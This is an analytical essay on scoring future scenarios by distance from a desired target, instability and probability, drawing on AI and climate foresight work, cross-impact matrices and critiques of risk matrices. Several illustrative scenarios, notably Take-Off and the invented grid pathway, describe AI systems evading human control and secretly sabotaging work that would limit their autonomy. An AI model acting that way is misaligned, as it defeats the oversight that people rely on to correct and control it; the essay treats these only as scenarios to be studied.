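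However, most of the order does not depend on the weights. Slow Burn is at least as close to the target as Transformation Economy on every dimension, and closer on two, so no set of positive weights can reverse their order. The same reasoning settles eight of the ten comparisons between scenarios. The two that depend on the weights are Augmented Growth against Slow Burn and Open Frontier against Transformation Economy. An analyst should report the eight settled comparisons first, because they hold for any positive weights.

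Adding or reweighting dimensions can change even these results. A finance ministry that wants AI to spread as widely as possible might add adoption to the target, with a desired score of 5. Slow Burn scores 1 for adoption, so its distance rises from 3 to 7. Transformation Economy scores 5, so its distance stays at 8. If the ministry gave adoption twice the weight, Transformation Economy would be closer to the target than Slow Burn.

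The axes do not measure some harms. In Slow Burn, many young people come to rely on AI companions for friendship and therapy, and fake media undermine trust in elections. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its axes do not focus explicitly on social effects, and suggests that policymakers develop points such as loneliness and inequality themselves. Other scenario authors use different dimensions. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive chart, places 34 possible futures according to how much control people keep and how well they live. A comfortable world run by machines would rate high on quality of life but low on human control.

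Both formulas also assume that the best score on one dimension is the same whatever happens on the others. Convergence Analysis gives a counterexample. People might prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and prefer AI that is easy to make safe. But if AGI is easy to make safe, they might want it sooner, to enjoy the benefits. The group would then need two target dates for AGI, one for each level of difficulty.

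### A distance measured in tonnes

Climate policy has a distance score in physical units. In its annual *Emissions Gap Report*, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much greenhouse gas the world will emit in a given year if countries keep their pledges, then subtracts what a desired pathway would allow. According to the summary of the October 2026 edition, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), emissions in 2035 under those pledges would be 6 billion tonnes higher than on a pathway likely to keep warming below 2°C. They would be 16 billion tonnes higher than on a pathway that probably limits peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100.

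Tonnes are easier to interpret than grades. Cutting 8 billion tonnes would close half of the larger gap, and readers can compare that gap with total emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. The unit still involves a judgement, because UNEP converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a chosen period. Methane counts for much more over 20 years than over 100.

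Even a distance in tonnes can shrink without any progress. The 2025 edition put the gaps for 2035 at 23 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 12 billion for 2°C, according to Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into 'Catastrophic Warming'* (2025). The drop in the 1.5°C gap from 23 to 16 billion tonnes, almost a third, came from a change in UNEP's target pathway. The old pathway assumed that cuts began in 2020 and allowed warming to exceed the limit by less than 0.1°C, which is no longer possible. The new one assumes that cuts begin in 2025 and allows a larger overshoot. Measured against the old pathway, the gap would have grown to 25 billion tonnes.

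The starting point can move as well. UNEP also compares countries' pledges with their actual policies, and this gap appears to have narrowed. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) attributes this largely to UNEP replacing the American pledge with projections based on current American policies after the United States left the Paris Agreement. Otherwise there was little overall progress.

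UNEP's summary gives the gap to both the old and new targets, so readers can see the effect of changing the target. Scenario authors should do the same when they revise a scored set. The UK axes have no fixed end points, because the Government Office for Science tells readers to interpret 1 and 5 relative to the present and to the time horizon. If a later edition covers 2035, a security score of 5 may describe a different world, and a smaller distance might only mean that the office has changed its expectations.

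A group could measure part of an AI scenario in physical units, such as the number of people who lose their jobs to AI and find no other work. It would have to rescale that number before adding it to grades, or 500,000 unemployed people would outweigh any difference in the grade for cooperation. Dividing each gap by the largest one possible puts all the dimensions on a scale from 0 to 1, but setting a higher maximum for a dimension then reduces its effect on the result, just as a lower weight would.

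### Unequal steps and hidden catastrophes

Both formulas treat the ordinal 1–5 scores as equally spaced, but in the scenario narratives, the step from 3 to 4 on displacement looks much larger than the step from 4 to 5. At a score of 3, people who lose their jobs generally find new ones. At 4, only half of them do, and unemployment reaches the level of a recession. At 5, unemployment is even higher, but half still find work.

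Suppose the group decides that the step from 3 to 4 is as bad as four ordinary steps. With equal weights, Transformation Economy moves from 8 to 11, Take-Off moves from 12 to 15, and Open Frontier stays at 8. Both spacings fit the order of the scores the office published, so the scores alone can't show which is right. If an analyst multiplies the distance by a probability, the product also depends on the spacing. The eight settled comparisons hold under any spacing because they use only the order of the scores on each axis.

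A more serious problem is that a good score on one dimension can offset a catastrophic score on another. A hypothetical world could score 1 for security, 5 for cooperation and 1 for displacement, meaning that AI systems evade human control and cause severe harm, but countries cooperate and nearly everyone has a job. Its distance from the target is 4 by either formula, less than Open Frontier's 8 or 4.69. Most people would probably prefer Open Frontier, where AI causes serious damage but people still control most systems.

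The usual remedy is to set a minimum score for a dimension, below which a state fails however well it does on the others. The analyst applies these thresholds first and compares distances only among the states that pass. With a minimum of 3 for security, the invented world, Open Frontier and Take-Off all fail. Thresholds require only that the scores are in the right order, so unequal steps between scores do not affect them.

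Choosing the threshold is harder than applying it. The table of axes describes only scores of 1 and 5, and none of the five scenarios scores 3 for security, so the report never describes a world that only just passes. The group could write the minimum in words, such as "operators can switch off any AI system that runs critical infrastructure". It should also decide on the minimum before seeing which scenarios would fail, or people may pick a threshold that lets the scenario they like pass.

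Scoring each state only by its largest gap also stops good scores from offsetting bad ones. Augmented Growth then scores 1, Slow Burn 2, Open Frontier 3, and both Transformation Economy and Take-Off 4. But Transformation Economy has a gap of 4 only on cooperation, while Take-Off has it on all three dimensions, including security. A group can treat the two states differently by setting a separate threshold for each dimension.

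### Whether the world can return

Two states can be equally far from the target even if the world can recover from only one of them. For example, two worlds might both score 1 for security and match on everything else. In one, companies have rushed out unreliable AI systems that cause widespread damage, and a recall would remove most of the danger. In the other, as in Take-Off, the leading AI system runs critical infrastructure and secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy, so the world might never recover.

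Both formulas give the same distance between two states in either direction. In reality, returning to a state can be much harder than leaving it. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 on its new pathway would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and storing it permanently. As Mail & Guardian points out, the world emits that much in about eight years. Removing it would take decades, and UNEP is unsure whether anyone can do it on that scale.

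The route also matters. Two worlds could both have 1.5°C of warming in 2100, even if one stayed at that level and the other first reached 1.8°C. Their temperatures would be equally close to the target. But UNEP warns that every extra fraction of a degree and every extra year above 1.5°C increases the risk of irreversible changes to ice sheets, ocean circulation and coral reefs, so the second world may have suffered damage that cooling can't reverse.

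Globaia describes the bad futures on its chart as the ones that cannot be reversed, but it makes that claim only in the accompanying text, because neither axis measures reversibility. Scenario authors can record reversibility separately by stating beside each distance what a return to the desired state would require, how long it would take and who could prevent it. For the invented pathway, they would note whether the grid operators still have trained staff.

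### Disagreement about the target

The Government Office for Science asks readers to consider whether policymakers or citizens in other parts of the world would prefer a different future. Changing the preferred future can alter the order of the scenarios far more than changing the formula. Suppose a second group agrees about security and cooperation but hopes machines will free people from work, so it wants a displacement score of 5. The table compares the two groups' absolute differences, with equal weights.

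| Scenario | Wants displacement at 1 | Wants displacement at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented Growth | 1 | 3 |
| Slow Burn | 3 | 7 |
| Open Frontier | 8 | 8 |
| Transformation Economy | 8 | 6 |
| Take-Off | 12 | 8 |

For the second group, Transformation Economy is closer than Slow Burn, and Take-Off is no further away than Open Frontier. The group might still reject Take-Off because of its security score, which is another reason to set a minimum. It might also want something the axis doesn't measure, such as an income for people without jobs.

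Publishing a column for each group is better than averaging their two targets. The average would set the displacement target at 3, which Open Frontier matches exactly, although neither group wants that scenario's significant layoffs in the most exposed sectors. Here both groups put Augmented Growth first, so their disagreement matters only when they compare the other four scenarios.

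## What an instability score measures

At the end of the invented pathway, the people legally in charge of a country's electricity grid cannot stop the AI agents that run it. An analyst could give this situation a high instability score because of the turmoil it would cause, or a low one because nobody can end it and it might last for decades. Scenario authors use "instability" for at least four quantities.

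| Quantity | Question it answers | How analysts express it |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | If this happened, how much would it disturb society and security? | An expert rating, for example from 0 to 1 |
| Inconsistency | Do the parts of the scenario push each other towards something different? | Points of influence |
| Exit rate | How likely is the world to leave this state within a year? | A probability per year |
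| Shock sensitivity | What would a disturbance of a given kind and size do to this state? | The share of trials that the state survives, or the time it takes to recover |

*Stability of cross impact matrices*, a 2022 paper on strategic planning, uses "stable" in another sense, to describe a ranking of factors that has stopped changing.

### Rating disruption

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used expert ratings to score how disruptive different AI developments would be. They split the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as how suddenly AI improves, how widely it spreads and who builds it first, each with three or four possible conditions. They count 47 conditions, though their table of results lists 46.

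AI researchers, risk analysts in defence and intelligence, and members of online AI safety forums were invited to take part. One set of questions asked how each condition would affect society and security if it occurred, and another asked how likely it was. Respondents completed 42 surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood. Many found impact harder to judge, which may explain the difference. Averaging the answers gave each condition two scores between 0 and 1. The table shows a selection.

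| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff: AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Countries enter an AI arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AI systems that seek influence become the main technical danger | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Advanced AI arrives in under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Competitive takeoff: rivals push AI forward over months or years | 0.50 | 0.55 |
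| Advanced AI comes first from the United States, Europe or close allies | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Countries and companies cooperate | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| AI companies agree on common, independently set safety standards | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The impact scores depend on whose security the respondents had in mind. Advanced AI scored 0.20 if the West developed it first and 0.66 if the Asia-Pacific region did. A panel recruited in Beijing might well reverse those figures.

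An impact score also doesn't measure how long the disturbance would last. A score of 0.88 could describe a fast takeoff that brings decades of turmoil, or one that puts a single AI system so firmly in charge that little changes afterwards.

### Why the likelihood ratings are not probabilities

Kilian and colleagues often write the likelihood scores as percentages, so that 0.66 for the arrival of advanced AI in 20 to 40 years becomes "66 percent". The other two answers on timing, under 20 years and over 40 years, scored 0.42 and 0.43. The three scores add up to 1.51, so they cannot be probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes.

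The definitions in the survey overlap slightly, but this does not explain the excess. "Under 20 years" ends in 2040, "20 to 40 years" covers 2035 to 2070, and "over 40 years" begins around 2062, so arrivals in 2035–2040 or 2062–2070 count twice. To reach a total of 1.51, the respondents would have had to put at least a 51% chance on those roughly 13 years. The figures for the three regions where advanced AI might first appear add up to 1.59, even though the regions hardly overlap.

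Kilian and colleagues describe their survey as an exercise in ranking conditions and say that they do not aim to predict any particular technological path. They told respondents to judge each condition independently. On that reading, the scores of 0.66 for 20 to 40 years and 0.42 for under 20 years mean that respondents found the longer timeline more plausible. Dividing the three timing scores by their total, 1.51, would make them add up to 1 but would not turn them into probabilities, because nobody asked respondents to divide 100% among the answers.

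The conditions form about 15 million complete combinations, so Kilian and colleagues worked with pairs and gave each pair the average of its two scores. A ranking alone does not justify this averaging. Fast takeoff has a likelihood score of 0.45, and centralised diffusion, in which a single laboratory or government programme holds the technology, has 0.38, so the pair gets 0.415. If these scores were probabilities, the chance of both conditions occurring could not exceed 38%, and if the two were independent it would be 0.45 × 0.38, or about 17%.

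An average score also doesn't have to fall when a scenario gains more conditions, although the scenario's probability usually does. Fourteen conditions that each score 0.5 average 0.5, but fourteen independent events that each have a probability of 0.5 all happen together about once in 16,000 tries.

The impact scores have a similar problem. Fast takeoff scores 0.88 and an arms race 0.86, so the pair averages 0.87, which makes a fast takeoff with an arms race slightly less disruptive than a fast takeoff alone. A fast takeoff with common safety standards scores 0.50, the same as a competitive takeoff by itself. Respondents might have agreed with that, but they never rated any pair.

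Kilian and colleagues then sorted 1,120 pairs into groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts items with similar numbers together. (The 46 conditions in the table form only 1,035 distinct pairs, so the model either counted some pairs twice or included conditions that the table omits.) The user chooses the number of groups. They chose four and wrote a future for each:

- Balancing Act: AI develops slowly while countries turn inward.
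- Accelerating Change: powerful companies and rival blocs advance AI faster than institutions can manage.
- Shadow Intelligent Networks: advanced abilities emerge from many connected AI systems.
- Emergence: a secretive programme in Asia achieves a fast takeoff during an arms race.

Clustering conditions with similar scores does not show that they would occur together. Accelerating Change, for example, combines geopolitical rivalry with improving safety standards and governance. Kilian and colleagues call some of its conditions "less intuitive" and welcome the unusual mixture, which may well make a useful story.

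They also calculated how closely the ratings of different dimensions rose and fell together. The correlation between the timing of advanced AI and the type of developer was 0.993, where 1 is the maximum. This figure describes a pattern in the survey answers, although they suggest that such correlations show how a change in one condition could affect another. To learn whether one development would cause another, researchers have to ask about that influence directly.

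### Whether the parts of a scenario fit together

Cross-impact balances, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, starts from that question. He developed it at ZIRIUS, a research centre at the University of Stuttgart. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* recommends it for subjects that researchers understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to think through unaided. Experts judge how strongly each value of one factor promotes or hinders each value of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. The analyst then checks whether the values in a scenario support one another.

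The invented matrix below has three factors: competition between AI developers (intense or relaxed), government oversight (loose or strict) and serious AI incidents (frequent or rare).

| Source of pressure | Towards intense competition | Towards loose oversight | Towards frequent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense competition | – | +2 | +1 |
| Relaxed competition | – | −2 | −1 |
| Loose oversight | +1 | – | +2 |
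| Strict oversight | −1 | – | −2 |
| Frequent incidents | −1 | −3 | – |
| Rare incidents | +1 | +1 | – |

Pressure towards the opposite value has the opposite sign, so frequent incidents push towards strict oversight with a strength of +3.

In a scenario with intense competition, loose oversight and frequent incidents, "intense" gets +1 from loose oversight and −1 from frequent incidents. Its total is 0, the same as for "relaxed", so there is no net push for competition to change. "Frequent" gets +1 from intense competition and +2 from loose oversight, for a total of 3 against −3 for "rare". "Loose" gets +2 from intense competition and −3 from frequent incidents, for a total of −1 against +1 for "strict". The scenario has loose oversight, but the scores favour "strict" by 2.

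The inconsistency score is the largest such gap for any factor, or 0 if every chosen value has at least as much support as its rivals. This scenario scores 2. With rare incidents instead of frequent ones, the score is 6, because intense competition and loose oversight both push towards frequent incidents (+3 against −3). On these judgements, a reckless race with so few incidents would need a lot of luck. The scenario with relaxed competition, strict oversight and rare incidents scores 0, making it the only consistent scenario of the eight possible. The remaining five score between 4 and 10.

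An analyst can also follow the pressures to see where a scenario leads. One rule is to change the factor with the largest gap, recalculate and repeat:

| Step | Competition | Oversight | Incidents | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Intense | Loose | Frequent | 2 |
| 1 | Intense | Strict | Frequent | 4 |
| 2 | Relaxed | Strict | Frequent | 6 |
| 3 | Relaxed | Strict | Rare | 0 |

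Frequent incidents bring stricter oversight, the incidents and oversight together reduce competition, and incidents then become rare. The score rises twice before it falls to 0, so a low inconsistency score does not mean that a world is about to settle. The steps also do not represent years, since the same transition takes two steps instead of three if all the factors with a gap change at once.

An inconsistent scenario can still happen. The world might spend a decade with intense competition, loose oversight and frequent incidents before governments react, and most of the harm could occur in that decade. An analyst who keeps only consistent scenarios would discard this scenario. Salo and colleagues object to using such filters in risk assessment for this reason.

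### Stable states that nobody would want

A consistent state can still be undesirable. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) used cross-impact balances to look for stable states of the whole world in 2040. Its 11 factors, from energy supply to type of government, have 45 possible values in total, which combine into 4.05 million scenarios. Only 11 scenarios are consistent, and human wellbeing is worse than today in ten of them. Nine of these ten are similar worlds of poverty, authoritarian rule and violence, which the paper calls "Illiberal Decline". The tenth, "Mad Max", is a general collapse in which central governments and global food production have failed. The eleventh has strong democracies, guided economic growth and falling environmental damage.

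The team also adds up the support for all the chosen values in a scenario and uses the total to measure how strongly the state reinforces itself. The collapse scores 116, while the five decline scenarios with the most scenarios leading to them score between 58 and 62. By this measure, the collapse is more stable than all five, so a low instability score doesn't make a state desirable.

In this matrix, a 3 instead of a 1 means the team was more confident about the direction of an influence, not that the influence was stronger. The collapse may therefore score as high as 116 partly because the team felt sure about what happens when everything fails at once.

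Homer-Dixon and colleagues go further and call the consistent scenarios the world's most probable futures. They measure each one's pull by counting the inconsistent scenarios that end up there when the pressures play out. More than three million end up in the decline scenarios, about 540,000 in the collapse and about 10,000 in the good world. Dividing 540,000 by the 4.05 million combinations gives 13%, but this would be the probability of collapse only if the world were equally likely to start from any of them. It starts from the present, and the team is looking for feasible routes from there to the good world. The researchers acknowledge that their values affect their judgements and plan to publish the matrix so that others can change the entries and rerun the analysis.

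### Panels simulated by a language model

To fill in a matrix of 15 factors with three values each, experts have to score 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 entries. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, gave this work to a language model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview played five experts on Germany's energy transition, each from a different field, such as regulation or public attitudes. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to challenge one another and not to converge too quickly, and then to agree on a score and a confidence level from 1 to 5 for each entry.

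The same model next played ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and environmentalists, who chose one of the pathways the matrix produced. Three more simulated experts converted that pathway into figures for energy models, such as a carbon price. Ross and Ross emphasise that the process takes days instead of months and leaves a full record. Readers can look up the argument behind any score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, whereas this is rarely possible with a human workshop.

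The five experts are less independent than they appear from their arguments, because one model, trained on one body of data, wrote all the parts. Its blind spots will tend to appear in every expert's answers. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, and that people could review or override the results at any stage. But in the run they describe, the model worked alone, and they report no comparison with the judgements of a human panel. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when they released it in April 2026.

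Errors in a few entries can change which scenarios count as stable. In the invented matrix, rare incidents push towards intense competition with a strength of +1, and the only consistent scenario of the eight has relaxed competition, strict oversight and rare incidents. If an expert, human or simulated, wrote +2 instead, that scenario would have an inconsistency score of 2, and none of the eight would be consistent.

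### The chance of leaving a state

People who ask whether a situation will last usually want to know its exit rate, the chance that the world leaves that state in a given year. If the exit rate is 5%, the chance of staying for ten years in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of leaving within ten years is about 40%. In general, the chance of leaving within n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the yearly chance. Multiplying 5% by ten gives 50%, which is too high because the world can only leave the state in a later year if it is still there.

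The table applies the formula to three states, with invented exit rates.

| State | Yearly chance of leaving | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have lost control of the grid | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| Governments run secret AI programmes | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Developers keep a voluntary truce on safety testing | 20% | 89% | More than 99.9% |

Loss of control is the most stable state in the table, and the truce is the least stable. An irreversible catastrophe might have an exit rate close to zero. An analyst who always treats a high exit rate as bad would rank these states in nearly the opposite order from most people.

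An exit can be good or bad, depending on where it leads. Suppose the 5% for secret programmes consists of a 3% chance of war and a 2% chance of a treaty that opens the programmes to inspection. The chance that the state ends in war within ten years is then 40% × 3/5, or 24%, and the chance that it ends in a treaty is 16%. Reporting both figures takes little extra work and is far more informative than reporting only the 40%.

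The estimators also need to define what counts as leaving a state. When one major power opens up its programme and others keep theirs secret, the world is still in the "secret programmes" state if that means at least one government runs a secret programme. It has left the state if the definition requires every major power to run one. The broader definition therefore produces a lower exit rate for the same world.

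The formula assumes that the exit rate is constant and that the analyst knows it. Suppose instead that the yearly rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of leaving within ten years is the average of 10% and 61%, or about 35%. Over fifty years it is 69%, compared with 92% for a known rate of 5%. The difference comes from the possibility that the state is very durable, which matters more over longer periods.

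How long a state has lasted is also evidence about its exit rate. An analyst might start out thinking that a state's annual exit rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The state has a 90% chance of surviving its first ten years at the lower rate and a 39% chance at the higher one. If it survives, the probability that its rate is 1% rises from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.39), or 70%. The chance of leaving the state in the next year is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 9%, or 3.4%, down from 5% at the start. So the analyst may reasonably lower her estimate for a state that has lasted, even if nothing about it has changed.

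Ross and Ross build similar probabilities into their model. Some factors, such as public acceptance of new energy projects, change randomly from one five-year period to the next. For each of these, the simulated experts agreed on the probability that it stays at the same level, moves by one level or moves by two. If the chance of staying were 80% per period, the yearly chance of leaving would be 1 − 0.8^(1/5), or 4.4%, assuming the factor does not leave and return within a period.

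In the pathway the stakeholders chose, public acceptance falls from high to medium between 2045 and 2050. The fall comes from a random draw, and nothing else in the scenario causes it. A writer turning the pathway into a story would be tempted to invent a reason, and readers might then think the reason came from the model.

### Sensitivity to a shock

An exit rate covers everything that might end a state, including how often shocks arrive. Shock sensitivity is the chance that a shock ends the state if it occurs. Suppose a major cyberattack on AI laboratories has a 10% chance of occurring each year and a 30% chance of ending the secret programmes if it occurs. Attacks contribute 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percentage points, to the exit rate. If gradual political change contributes 2 points, the exit rate is about 5%. Another state could have the same exit rate with no sensitivity to cyberattacks. Better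 computer security would make the secret programmes more durable, but not the other state.

A state may survive small shocks but not large ones, so an instability score needs to specify the size of the shock. *Large scale scenarios as boundary conditions* (Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha, 2019) defines a usable global scenario as a state of the world that remains stable under small disturbances from local and regional activity. A scenario that meets this definition could still collapse after a world war.

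In the invented matrix, every other scenario leads to the only consistent one, so it has the strongest possible pull on Homer-Dixon and colleagues' count, but a tiny shock can upset it. This scenario combines relaxed competition, strict oversight and rare incidents, and its support for "intense" and "relaxed" competition is tied at 0. Any extra push towards rivalry, such as one developer's surprise breakthrough, therefore tips competition to "intense". The matrix then returns to the original scenario in five steps: loose oversight, frequent incidents, strict oversight, relaxed competition and finally rare incidents. If the extra push never goes away, the cycle repeats.

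Ross and Ross distinguish two kinds of shock. A structural shock randomly changes the entries in the matrix to test what happens if the experts have misjudged how the factors influence each other. They report robustness as the share of runs in which a scenario stays consistent after such changes. Suppose that only the influence of rare incidents on competition is uncertain, and that it is equally likely to be above or below +1. The invented consistent scenario then stays consistent in half of the runs, however small the changes are, because any increase breaks the tie. If the influence of strict oversight on intense competition were −2 instead of −1, the scenario would have a margin of safety. It would stay consistent in about 75% of runs with the widest spread that Ross and Ross use for an uncertain entry (a standard deviation of 1.5) and in practically all runs with the narrowest (0.2).

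A dynamic shock temporarily raises or lowers the support for particular values without changing the matrix. Part of the shock carries over into the next period. With a carry-over of 0.65, a shock of 1 point shrinks to 0.65 after one period, 0.42 after two and 0.27 after three, unless new shocks arrive.

*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026), a second paper that had not been peer-reviewed, proposes several measures of what a shock does along a pathway. The consistency margin is the inconsistency score with its sign reversed, except that it turns positive when every chosen value has more support than it needs. Distance is the number of factors that differ from the consistent scenario the pressures lead to, and recovery time is the number of steps needed to reach consistency. The cumulative burden is the sum of the inconsistency scores for all periods. If each step in the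 invented example took one period, the world with intense competition, loose oversight and frequent incidents would start at a distance of 3, recover in three steps and accumulate a burden of 2 + 4 + 6 + 0 = 12.

A world's distance from the consistent one can understate its recovery time. The world with intense competition, loose oversight and rare incidents differs from the consistent world in only two factors, but it needs four steps to get there because incidents have to become frequent before governments tighten oversight.

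Ross tested the measures on the German matrix from the simulated panel. He ran 500 pathways through six periods from 2025 to 2050, with random structural shocks throughout and one amplified shock in 2030. On average, 43% of the periods ended in an inconsistent scenario, and the cumulative burden was 16.5. That is about 2.6 inconsistent periods per pathway, with an average inconsistency score of 6.4.

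These figures depend partly on a limit in the program, which could change only seven of the 15 factors per period before it had to stop. Ross set this limit deliberately because most periods would otherwise have ended in the same consistent scenario, making the pathways much alike. A higher limit would generally reduce the burden without any change in the real energy system, so the figures do not show that Germany's energy transition is fragile.

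In another set of 500 runs, Ross drew a new matrix for every period to represent uncertainty about how the factors influence each other, and applied both kinds of shock. Fourteen pathways, or 2.8%, ended with high emissions, an outcome almost absent from the other sets. Analysts relying on a single best-guess matrix might have overlooked it. But Ross warns that 2.8% is not a validated probability. One reason for caution is that he let the spread of each entry grow sixfold between 2025 and 2050, whereas the simulated panel that produced the data had settled on a factor of 1.5. If he started from the same spreads as Ross and Ross, an entry with the lowest confidence would have a standard deviation of 9 by 2050, on a scale that runs only from −3 to +3. Most draws for such an entry would land at either end of the scale, almost regardless of what the experts had said.

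## Combining the scores for a decision

The people an analyst advises will often ask her to combine each pathway's probability, distance and measure of instability into a single number, but she may not need to. If one pathway is both likelier and worse than another, any sensible formula will rank it higher. Merging the scores becomes tempting when they rank the pathways differently, or when there are too many pathways to study one by one.

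### Profile, matrix or composite

| Form | What the reader sees | Decision it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Each score on its own, with its range | Choosing between a few options after arguing about what matters most | An overall ranking |
| Matrix of likelihood against severity | The cell and colour of each pathway | Sorting a long list into what needs closer study and what can wait | Differences within a cell, and the total risk |
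| Composite | One number from a fixed formula | Ranking many similar items, or following one item over time | Which scores produced the total |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between a composite and a profile. It uses 65 weighted criteria to grade the documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The totals run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A reader can rank the companies from these totals, but a company that wants to improve needs the scores for separate dimensions. The median for risk governance is 20%, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75%. The median for risk analysis is 17%, but copying the best practice would raise a company's score only to 39%. So the typical company could fix much of its governance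 by copying its peers, but good risk analysis is scarce among the 12 companies.

Wisakanto and colleagues think that reducing an AI system's risks to a single figure loses critical information. Their workbook gives each scenario a risk level from 0 to 9, based on its severity and likelihood. The summary reports the highest level in each group, because an average would understate a grave scenario grouped with several minor ones. It also shows how the risks are distributed across six dimensions, such as infrastructure failure and the breakdown of governance. A highest level of 7 could come from one scenario or thirty, so readers also need the accompanying table, which counts the scenarios in each cell.

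### When the formula decides the ranking

In an invented example, pathway A has a probability of 2.5% and a distance score of 9, and pathway B has a probability of 30% and a distance score of 1.

| Pathway | Probability × distance | Probability × distance squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 × 9 = 0.225 | 0.025 × 81 = 2.025 |
| B | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 |

B ranks first in one column, and A is almost seven times as high in the other. Squaring the distances doesn't change their order, so if only their order is meaningful, they give no reason to prefer either column.

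B is 12 times as likely as A, so A deserves priority if its end state is more than 12 times as bad as B's. The analyst can resolve the dispute without multiplying any grades by asking the group that set the target whether they would accept an extra 12% chance of B's end state to remove a 1% chance of A's. If they would, A comes first.

Scoring the probabilities as well can reverse the ranking again. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists the five likelihood bands in the UK's National Risk Register as below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. If the analyst numbers the bands 1 to 5, A gets 3 and B gets 5. The products are now 3 × 9 = 27 and 5 × 1 = 5, which puts A first, although nobody has changed their mind about either pathway.

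Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, discusses a US Army matrix that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequences from 1 to 4, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. He finds no explanation for the weights. He also describes the result as a product, but the printed scores match a weighted sum, which can rank events differently from a product. In the weighted sum, a catastrophe that will "almost never" happen scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, and an almost certain but negligible event scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Multiplying gives the catastrophe 1 × 4 = 4 and the negligible event 5 × 1 = 5, which reverses their order. Including the weights in the product would not change its ranking, because they would multiply every score by the same 0.24.

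Such indices can soundly be combined by adding them if each step stands for a fixed ratio. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces a maritime guideline that adds a frequency index to a severity index, so that the sum is a logarithm of the risk. If each step is a tenfold increase, frequency 1 with severity 4 gives 5, and frequency 2 with severity 2 gives 4, so the first risk is ten times as large. Multiplying the indices would give 4 for both. The method needs a severity scale in real units, such as deaths or money, and most distance scores have no such units.

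### Cox's critique of risk matrices

A risk matrix usually colours each cell green, yellow or red to show how urgently someone should act. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

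The second error follows from the shape of the cells. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument. If risk is probability times severity, points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, the curve through the middle of that edge would have some green points above it and some red points below it, so part of the green cell would be riskier than part of the red one. A matrix that keeps all its red points riskier than all its green ones therefore needs a third colour between them.

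Cox added two more requirements. A small rise in probability and severity must not take a hazard straight from green to red, and cells that contain equal risks should share a colour, at least at the extremes. With three colours, these rules allow only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix. The row and column for the lowest levels are green, the cell where both levels are highest is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

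Even this matrix can rank a larger risk below a smaller one. If both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds, a hazard with probability 0.32 and severity 0.9 is green, with a risk of 0.29, while a hazard at 0.35 on both axes is yellow, with a risk of only 0.12. Pathway A would be green however bad its end state, because its 2.5% probability is in the lowest third. Narrower bands for small probabilities would help, but only if the severity scale also has enough range to distinguish a costly accident from a permanent loss of control.

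Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance, when hazards become more severe as they become less likely. For example, suppose a matrix splits each axis into two levels at 0.5, and each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, with a risk of 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, while one with probability 0.65 and severity 0.1 is rated medium, with a risk of only 0.065. Every "low" hazard in this set is riskier than every "medium" one, so tossing a coin would do better than following the matrix. Eight to Late notes that mixtures of likely nuisances and unlikely disasters are common. Pathways A and B are one such mixture, and a set of AI scenarios will often contain more.

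Many organisations also ignore the colouring rules. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review of oil-industry papers that found inconsistent colours in most matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

### What practitioners reply

Defenders of the matrix mostly use it for sorting. The Ministry of Defence recommends it early in a project as a "coarse sift" to direct detailed analysis to the most significant problems, and values it as a picture that non-specialists can follow. The ministry accepts that the risk within one cell can vary by a factor of 100 if each band covers a factor of ten, and that a matrix shows problems one at a time and gives no total. It says that nobody should rely on a matrix alone for complex or high-consequence issues.

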